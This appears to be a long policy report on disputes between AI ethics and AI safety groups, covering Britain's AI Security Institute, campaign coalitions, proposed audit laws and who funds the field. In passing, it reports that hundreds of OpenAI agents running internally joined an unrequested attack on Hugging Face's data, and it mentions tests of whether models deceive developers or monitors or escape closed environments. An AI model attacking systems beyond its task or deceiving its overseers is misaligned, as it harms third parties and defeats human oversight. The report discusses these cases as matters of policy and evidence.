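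The British institute has a stronger position within its own government but a weaker one with the companies, most of which are American. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, but notes that it has no legal power to make companies provide models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It dropped the request after 17 days (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt the institute's main work just by asking.

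The AI Security Institute also does work that does not depend on access. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. The institute can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use the gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before an ability that one company keeps behind safeguards becomes available to everyone.

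By late 2026 the institute was advising the prime minister directly. The government had promised it an extra £120 million in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited a letter from the institute warning that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. The institute also wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Safety groups had given similar warnings for years, but a prime minister can dismiss campaigners more easily than his own testing body. Burnham asked the institute to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according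 to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

### Campaign groups

Encode, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute try to put political pressure on companies and governments. The Future of Life Institute relies heavily on famous signatories and a large endowment, while the other three depend more on volunteers, protests and direct contact with politicians.

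Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a teenager in 2020 to oppose a Californian ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with risk scores. Encode therefore began by opposing the same kind of software as COMPAS, and only later took up the dangers of advanced AI. It organises young people, who were largely absent from the expert workshops of 2016 and will live with the effects of AI for longest.

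PauseAI began in the Netherlands and wants an international halt to training the most powerful systems. Its supporters protest outside AI companies and at summits. In August 2025 its British branch published an open letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise by releasing a model without enough information about its tests. It is easier to argue in public about whether a company kept a specific promise than about the probability of extinction.

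ControlAI concentrates on persuading legislators one at a time. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. That is a considerable number for a small group, though it is better evidence of access to politicians than of public support.

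## Why do ethics and safety groups disagree, and when do they cooperate?

Few organisations have worked on both the present harms of AI and the risks of more advanced systems. Encode is an exception, having moved from opposing bail algorithms to campaigning on advanced AI. Some leaders on each side think the other is doing damage. Critics from AI ethics argue that talk of extinction helps companies shape the rules and distracts from people whom AI already harms. Safety researchers reply that more capable systems bring larger dangers, and that governments can work on both problems at once.

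Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call the conflict "apparent" and note that it became much more visible through press coverage, open letters and social media. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023), the factions are also competing over power and how society distributes resources. That seems right, but they disagree about facts too, especially what AI systems are and what they could become.

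### The reply to the pause letter

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that large language models string together likely words without understanding them, pick up prejudices from internet text and use a lot of energy. Two years later the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in the first footnote of its pause letter.

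Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" together, replied within days to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought these were overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype". They named three existing harms: companies exploited workers and took people's data, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for the safety of their products.

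They objected mainly to the letter's picture of AI as a powerful mind that might act against us. They thought that people and companies cause the harm, and that talk of digital minds makes it easier to forget who is responsible. On this view, if a hospital's program denies someone treatment, the hospital that chose the program and the company that sold it are responsible.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that the same ideas drive both the people racing to build AGI and many of those who warn about it. They group these ideas under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority). They trace these movements back to twentieth-century eugenics.

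The history may help explain why some wealthy people find AGI so exciting, but we cannot tell from it whether AGI is dangerous. A belief can be true wherever it came from, and Geoffrey Hinton came to his fears through decades of work on neural networks.

The paper also makes a better argument, based on engineering. An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it has to carry. Nobody can list the normal operating conditions of a system meant to do anything anywhere, so nobody can test it properly. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a defined purpose. Many safety researchers would accept nearly all of this reasoning, since they worry about powerful systems that nobody can test.

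### What safety researchers answer

When Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety released the 2023 statement on extinction, he responded to the criticism that such warnings distract from present harms. He listed bias and misinformation among the urgent risks and wrote that societies can manage several at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He thought it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them.

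The safety side also argues that AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. A chatbot that invents a legal case can embarrass a lawyer, but an equally unreliable agent with access to a company's servers can do far more damage. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had long expected fairly gradual progress. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" that people would catastrophically and irreversibly lose control of AI in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

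Hendrycks is right that the two concerns are compatible in principle, but they can still compete for a legislature's limited time or a foundation's limited budget.

### The positions in 2026

Gebru was still critical of warnings about an AI catastrophe in an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She described their message as a bargain in which AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the recent warnings to AI companies' planned share sales and their interest in defence contracts. She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why climate change was not the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single person, but AI could.

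Her account fits a chief executive who wants both investors and lenient rules, but not PauseAI's volunteers or a researcher who gives up valuable shares to criticise a former employer. It is also hard to see what would count against the account if both a share sale and a cancelled share sale are signs of self-interest. Gebru told Duran that the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares.

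In an October interview with Democracy Now!, summarised in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she made the more specific charge that technology leaders present faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation so that nobody holds them liable under existing law. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the rules that govern it. This charge is easier to check because there are records of lobbying.

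Heidy Khlaaf of AI Now, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects mainly to the quality of the evidence. According to the AI Now Institute's press summaries, she told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove them wrong. She told *Nature* that AI's unreliability in life-or-death settings worried her much more than extinction, which she called "fear-mongering".

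Bareis, Ackerl and Heil give her some support. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented literature with bold but often unsubstantiated claims. Researchers can't test human extinction directly, but they can test some of the steps that would lead to it, such as whether models deceive their developers or escape closed environments. Apollo Research's tests and the Hugging Face attack provide evidence on those steps.

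Khlaaf and the safety groups interpret that attack differently. She told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped OpenAI's agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. A safety researcher would probably stress that hundreds of agents joined an attack nobody had asked for. Both can be right, since weak security and the agents' behaviour can both contribute to an attack. But the two problems need different remedies. Better security would have been enough in this case, though a more capable model might find a way around it.

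The Future of Life Institute has moved closer to its critics, at least in the issues it raises. Its president and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, now leads his case against AI companies with harm to children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. Gebru and her colleagues had raised the last of these in their 2023 reply.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In recent months, Bender has repeated the claim that AI companies point to dangers for humanity to distract people from environmental damage and exploited workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

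Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they could not pick a convenient analysis later. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then rated their concern about various risks.

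Participants were already much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. Those who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about one harm means worrying less about another.

However, a few headlines are mild exposure compared with years of news coverage, and the people who matter most here may be ministers, editors and donors. Unlike survey respondents, who can worry about everything, they have to decide what to work on. Research output offers a rough check. In the conference papers counted for *Whose Safety?*, ethics kept its share of the total while safety grew, which does not look like safety crowding out ethics. The British government did explicitly remove bias from the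 AI Security Institute's priorities in 2025, but in favour of crime and national security, so extinction talk was at most an indirect cause.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts AI companies with the American cigarette companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. It argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks. This strategy makes sense if, instead of strict regulation, it leads to rules that deal with distant dangers and leave the companies' present business alone, or to rules the companies write themselves.

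The largest AI companies were planning their own standards body in September 2026, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). But that same month, the same fears led safety groups to demand that the government take rule-making away from the companies. Warnings about extinction seem to strengthen calls for regulation in general, whether companies or the government would write it.

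### How rarely the two fields work together

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh showed that researchers in the two fields write about different subjects. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller studied who writes with whom, using 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. They linked co-authors in a network and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics.

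If the ethics and safety fields were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, about half of all collaborations would cross between them. With a 70 to 30 split, 42 per cent would. The actual share was below 20 per cent, so the separation is real. Hostility may not be the cause, because researchers usually write with people from their own laboratory, and specialists in any two subjects would probably show some separation.

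Roytburg and Miller also found that about 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields. When they removed a small number of authors who connected the fields from the network, the fields became much more separate. If a few of those authors changed jobs or subjects, most of the contact could disappear. The study's sample leaves out law and social science journals, which publish a lot of ethics research, so it may miss some cooperation.

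### The Pro-Human alliance

Campaigners have cooperated more easily than researchers have. In March 2026 a coalition met in New Orleans to approve the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which its members had drafted over several workshops. The Future of Life Institute's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026) describes 33 principles under five headings: human control, concentration of power, human experience, liberty, and the responsibility of companies. The principles would deny AI systems legal personhood, require bots to identify themselves, and make executives criminally liable for certain extreme harms.

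The supporters included the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it, as did Steve Bannon and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. In a poll on the principles, 83 per cent of Americans agreed that humanity must stay in control of AI. Few people would tell a pollster they disagreed, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

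Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and still advises it, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as an individual. The organisations shown on its website include PauseAI and ControlAI, but not AI Now or Gebru's institute, DAIR.

Aguirre also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute, Mila (the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded) and the Omidyar Network, an early funder of AI Now. The members plan to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages and help countries other than the United States and China cooperate on AI. AI Now is not listed as a member.

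DAIR's absence from the declaration is unsurprising, given Gebru's low opinion of the Future of Life Institute. AI Now is also absent, although it agrees with much of what the declaration says about corporate power. But it had its own alliance with More Perfect Union, and the two held the People's AI Assembly in October. It also rejects the claims about extinction that brought many of the declaration's supporters to the subject.

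### Four letters with few shared names

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters that appeared between July and October 2026. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which co-leads the project behind one of the letters.

| Letter | Organisers | Signatories | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier (July) | AI company employees, with support from Encode and another nonprofit | 1,386 employees of leading AI companies | Time to build security and oversight |
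| Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators (September) | AI Evaluator Forum | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Conditions for credible outside testing |
| Trust Needs Evidence (October) | Researchers at Brookings and the Council on Foreign Relations | 141 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments | Independent tests that countries can compare |
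| Centering Human Rights in AI Governance (October) | MAP-AI, a project based partly in Delhi | 84 academics, experts and organisations, mostly from outside the West | Rights, inequality and wide participation |

All four groups were responding at least partly to the speed of AI development, and all wanted independent oversight. Three also called for shared standards. Yet relatively few people signed more than one letter, and the organisers worked more or less independently. Pielemeier sees this as a serious lack of coordination.

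A lawmaker might reasonably be more impressed by four groups that reached similar conclusions separately than by one group that circulated the same text. But the groups' different concerns make it harder to decide what to put in a bill. The AI company employees addressed the US government and worried mostly about competition between developers. The MAP-AI signatories worried about countries whose regulators lack the staff and money to oversee the products that reach them. Independent testing of a few American models would do much more to address the employees' concern than the signatories'.

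### What each side would want from a testing law

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Suppose a large developer submits a new model under such a law. The auditors check whether it can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or deceive a monitor. The model passes, and a small software firm then builds it into a fraud-scoring program for a welfare department. The program wrongly flags honest claimants who share an address. The audit could not have caught this, because nobody tested the model on benefit claims and the law does not cover firms that small.

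If the law instead required only tests for discrimination in actual use, the welfare department would find and fix the fault. But nobody would have examined what the model could do before release inside the developer's offices, where OpenAI's agents were running when they attacked Hugging Face.

Neither side has a single agreed position, but their published work suggests that they would ask for roughly the following:

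| Part of the law | Safety groups | Ethics groups |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors test | Dangerous abilities and loss of control | Errors, discrimination and effects on workers |
| When they test | Before release, and during internal use | Before each important use, and regularly afterwards |
| Who is covered | The few largest developers | Also small vendors and the agencies that buy from them |
| After a failed test | The developer stops until it has safeguards | The buyer cannot use the system, and people harmed can sue |
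| Who sees the results | Regulators, with dangerous details kept secret | The public, especially those affected |

A law could include both columns, but it would cost more and cover far more companies. The two sides already agree that testing should be compulsory, that auditors should be independent and that companies should not write the rules. In 2023 AI Now and two other nonprofits proposed Zero Trust AI Governance, which rejected self-regulation. *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation*, published by PYMNTS, reported that the proposal relied heavily on enforcing existing consumer and discrimination law. Khlaaf argued in *Nature* in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and real penalties, as banks and airlines do.

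Six days before her article appeared, the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's political arm joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in demanding binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits. In their letter to the Senate's leaders, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential". AI Now and DAIR did not sign, and that wording would have made signing difficult for them.

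OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Ethics critics can cite this as support for their theory, since the bill focuses on catastrophic risk and would not cover most current uses of AI. Safety groups can answer that outside auditors would still see information OpenAI now keeps private. The audits' usefulness would depend largely on who picks and pays the auditor, a problem AI Now raised about company audits in 2023.

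The hardest test of cooperation is whether federal law should replace state law. An earlier bill, the Great American AI Act, proposed auditing the leading developers twice a year in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions and consumer advocates. The safety groups that signed the September letter told senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones, though a group that cared only about extinction might have been tempted by the earlier bill's terms.

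Safety groups had their own reasons to refuse a freeze on state AI laws, because it could undo some of their gains as well as consumer protections. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on the most advanced models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress had still passed nothing to replace these state laws. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

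## Who pays for the work, and does the money shape it?

The safety and ethics groups that disagree about testing laws also rely on different donors, and the safety donors give much more. Public records contain few examples of a donor ordering anyone to change a finding. There is better evidence that money affects which subjects people study, which organisations exist and, in at least some cases, who feels free to criticise whom.

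### The funders of safety work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

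*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, covers eleven funders. Its figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is double what Longview had moved by June. The bulletin also counts some money twice, omits the Future of Life Institute, and puts Coefficient's 2025 funding at $400 million, about $50 million more than Coefficient reports. These errors could shift the total by a few hundred million dollars, but Coefficient would still supply roughly half of it or more.

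A small group of people chooses the grants. The bulletin's staff estimates for all eleven funders add up to about 110 people, 70 of them at Coefficient.

### The public-interest foundations

On the ethics side, the main new funder is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network. In October 2025 they promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*. Each foundation makes its own grants in these areas, and the coalition also has a shared fund. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb AI developers' influence* (2025) described the aim as reducing developers' control over the technology.

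That is an average of $100 million a year across five broad subjects. Coefficient recently approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, which does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). By comparison, AI Now and DAIR were among nine groups that each received $500,000 from Humanity AI, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good* (2026).

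| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety only) | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI safety only) | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, some of them invested |
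| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences (AI safety only) | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| Humanity AI (public-interest work) | Began in October | About $100 million, if spread evenly | Ten foundations |

The gap is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the ten foundations also funded work on technology before they formed the coalition, and universities pay the salaries of many ethics researchers. Nobody seems to have added up that money.

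Even the safety total is small beside what one developer spends. Anthropic's revenue and operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 imply costs of about $34.5 billion. All the safety grants expected for the full year would cover about 5 per cent of that. The gap shows how easily a company could outspend every independent group that studies it, although Anthropic's costs include serving its customers, so this is not a comparison of safety research with other research.

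### Money from the AI companies and their staff

Companies already provide about half of the Partnership on AI's revenue, and Facebook paid for Munich's ethics institute. The gifts now expected are far larger.

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which made the foundation the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of the stake. By December 2026 it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost (2026). The foundation says its AI safety funding includes independent testing and new industry standards, so a charity whose wealth is in OpenAI shares may end up paying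 the people who test OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created three more sources of money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a company fund holding 5 per cent of the shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company will add up to three shares for each one they give. The seven founders have promised 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

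Little of this money is available yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of what they give will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Safety groups are preparing for it anyway. Coefficient says it is expanding the field now partly so that organisations can use a possible wave of new donations.

This would tie some of the field's income to Anthropic's share price. *TechCrunch* valued the company fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares at $156 billion when the price was about $95. At that rate, each one-dollar fall in the price would reduce the total by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as all the safety grants expected in 2026. A group that hoped for a share of the money would benefit financially if Anthropic did well, and so have a reason to want that, even if nobody at Anthropic contacted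 it.

Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards. Canelakes counts this as policy spending, not charity. The gift is a more direct form of influence than a research grant because it is meant to change what governments do.

### How a donor can change the work without giving orders

Donors most obviously influence the choice of subject, and they say so openly. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient's staff closed one open call for proposals to spend more time identifying missing organisations and recruiting founders. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute to interest leading mathematicians in safety 12 days after first speaking to the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

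Humanity AI also steers its grantees. Its $10 million open call gives priority to open-weight or open-source models where a project relies on AI (Humanity AI, 2026). That may be a good policy, but it would give a union a reason to choose an open model even if the union thought a closed one would serve its members better.

It is legitimate for donors to choose their causes, but a few donors' judgements can become the priorities of a whole field. If Coefficient's staff are wrong about which dangers matter most, hundreds of researchers may work on the wrong problems, and no other safety funder is big enough to correct the mistake.

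Donors can also shift the balance of opinion in a field by choosing which groups to keep funding. This can happen even if nobody changes their mind and every surviving group could truthfully say that no donor had interfered with its work. Suppose there are 50 groups that criticise AI companies and 50 that are friendly with them, and each year donors renew funding for 80 per cent of the critics and 90 per cent of the others. After five years about 16 critics and 30 friendly groups remain, so the critics' share has fallen from a half to just over a third.

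A case from 2017 suggests how money might shape a research organisation's work. New America, a Washington think tank, had received more than $21 million from Google, its then chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation. Its Open Markets team, which studied monopolies, published a statement praising a European fine against Google. Schmidt complained, and within about two months New America parted with the team, as Kenneth Vogel reported in *The New York Times*. New America denied that Google had caused the break and blamed the team leader's lack of openness with colleagues. Both accounts could be partly right. The team survived as an independent institute, but a less well-known team might not have found new donors in time.

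Developers can influence evaluators without funding them. Only the developer can give an evaluator such as METR permission to test an unreleased model, whereas another donor can replace a lost grant.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the stronger accusation that companies invented the fear of AI to help their businesses. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. He also points out that several company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

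This is convincing evidence that company money did not create the worry. We can infer much less from it about whether money affects which remedies people recommend or which companies they criticise. An academic with no company affiliation may still have a company grant.

### Company money in computer science

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. The Abdallas searched the published CVs of 135 computer science professors who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could identify funding sources for 83 of them, and 48 of the 83 (58 per cent) had at some point received a grant, fellowship or similar support from one of 14 technology companies.

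Of 33 professors who had worked on AI ethics, 19 (also 58 per cent) had received such funding. When Abdalla and Abdalla included internships, jobs and other financial ties, the number rose to 32.

CVs were missing for 52 of the AI professors. If none of them had company funding, the true share would be 36 per cent, and if all of them had it, 74 per cent. The four universities are among the most attractive to companies, so the figures would probably be lower elsewhere. A student fellowship from fifteen years ago also counts the same as a large current grant. The study shows that ties were common at leading departments, but it does not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from those without them.

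Later work confirms that the ties are widespread. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues examined 78,187 papers on language processing and found that industry's presence among authors grew by 180 per cent between 2017 and 2022, with a few companies responsible for most of it. Hiring explains part of this growth, because language models were becoming commercially valuable in those years. A professor who joins a company studies its problems as part of the job, without any improper inducement.

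*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) comes closer to measuring an effect. It reports that half the social media research in top journals had industry ties that the authors could have disclosed, but most did not. Research with these ties was less likely to be about the effects of a platform's own large-scale features. Money may have affected the choice of subject, but companies may also seek out researchers who already prefer other subjects. The study concerns social media, so it is only indirect evidence about AI.

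### Who pays the advisers in Congress?

Safety funders have faced similar suspicion in Washington. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was the main backer of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of these offices were working on AI legislation. Critics told him the fellows could draw attention towards catastrophic risks and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading companies from competitors.

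Horizon replied that it had no policy agenda, did not select people for their beliefs about long-term risk and placed fellows with a range of views. Two months later Bordelon reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were supporting AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Congress has used outside fellows for decades because its offices are short of technical staff.

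A donor who pays for a fellow has less control than one who pays a lobbyist, because the fellow works for the legislator. But a donor who decides which kinds of expert are cheaply available can influence what a busy office hears. Bordelon documented the placements well but did not show that a fellow was responsible for any particular clause in a bill, which would be very hard to prove.

### The groups that did not sign

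In November 2026, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that some safety organisations, which he did not name, agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement but feared losing funding or relationships if they signed it.

This is the most direct recent report of self-censorship in the field, but it is second-hand, and nobody can ask the groups whether Hendrycks described their reasons correctly. He also had an interest in suggesting that support for the statement went beyond its signatories. Constantin reported that his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, organised the statement, although the centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes it only as having joined the coalition. A group might also have told Hendrycks it agreed with the statement as a polite way of declining to sign.

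But the fear he described is plausible. Tuna and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Tuna and Moskovitz had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid personally profiting (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The transfer removes a personal gain, but the friendships remain, and Tuna and Moskovitz still have an interest in how much the nonprofit will have to give away. The statement also came out just as thousands of Anthropic employees were about to become possible donors.

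Dependence on Coefficient did not stop everyone from signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, the organisation for which Coefficient approved its largest ever AI safety grant. But a five-person group waiting to hear about next year's salaries might reasonably be more cautious than a prominent researcher with a very large grant. There is no public evidence that Coefficient or Anthropic threatened anybody.

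### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also impose legal costs on their critics. In 2025 OpenAI used its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies.

A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, that August. Calvin said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting SB 53, the state's bill on advanced AI.

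Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief in the case supporting part of Musk's position. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owned a competitor. Kwon said subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

Kwon's question was fair where there was a visible link to Musk, such as Encode's brief or Musk's early grants to the Future of Life Institute. His explanation fits the breadth of the demands less well. A list of donors would show whether Musk was paying, but messages with legislators about a state bill would mainly reveal a critic's political plans. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which had not taken part in the case, said he received a demand covering the journalists, congressional offices and former employees he had talked to about the restructuring.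 Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

Whatever OpenAI intended, a company with billions of dollars can afford this kind of dispute far more easily than a charity with a handful of staff. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover his group. The main recipients continued to speak out after the subpoenas. Encode helped employees of AI companies organise an open letter in July 2026, and lawyers at another recipient published a detailed assessment of OpenAI's restructuring. Some smaller groups may have read about the subpoenas and chosen an easier subject, but it is hard to know how many.

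### What the usual protections can do

A donor can give money without attaching it to a project. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 nonprofits, which may use any company's AI tools or none. For a separate $2 million programme on AI and children, OpenAI agreed that researchers would control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). Such terms protect a study once it has begun, but not a researcher who wants another grant afterwards. OpenAI also chose the subject, which was children rather than, for example, its own corporate structure.

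Disclosing who funded a study takes little effort and lets readers look for conflicts of interest. But readers who learn that a company paid for a study still don't know whether to discount it slightly or ignore it. Disclosure statements also can't show which studies researchers decided not to propose.

A group with several donors can risk offending one of them. It is also less exposed if one donor's money disappears. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost money that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had promised. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned from this not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several donors offers less protection if they share an interest. A group with ten donors who all hold Anthropic shares may still worry about offending that company.

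AI Now refuses company money, so no company can threaten to withdraw it, but foundations can still influence which subjects it studies. An evaluator that refused everything companies offer, including access, could test only public models. The Future of Life Institute's separate endowment, which came from Vitalik Buterin's gift, offers the strongest protection against pressure from any donor. Very few groups will ever receive such an endowment, and none of these arrangements would have stopped a subpoena.

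## What is ethics washing, and when is the charge fair?

Ethics washing means using ethical language, bodies or funding to look responsible or avoid regulation without changing conduct. People who make the charge may mean any of these claims:

- Companies intend to deceive the public.
- Ethics bodies delay regulation, whatever anyone intends.
- Ethics is the wrong tool, because the real problem is the companies' power.

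Only private messages or testimony could prove an intention to deceive, and these seldom become public. Delay is easier to check because drafts, dates and lobbying positions often become public. The claim about power is mainly about which remedies could work, so it could be right even if every company were sincere. The best-documented cases offer reasonable evidence of weakened rules but little evidence of deceit. The charge seems fairest when a company takes credit for an ethics body whose work it can ignore or suppress.

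### A substitute for law

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) traces the term to a talk by Chris Marsden at a Cambridge conference in May 2018. Wagner argues that policymakers who were unable or unwilling to regulate technology treated ethics as the soft option, so it became the new industry self-regulation.

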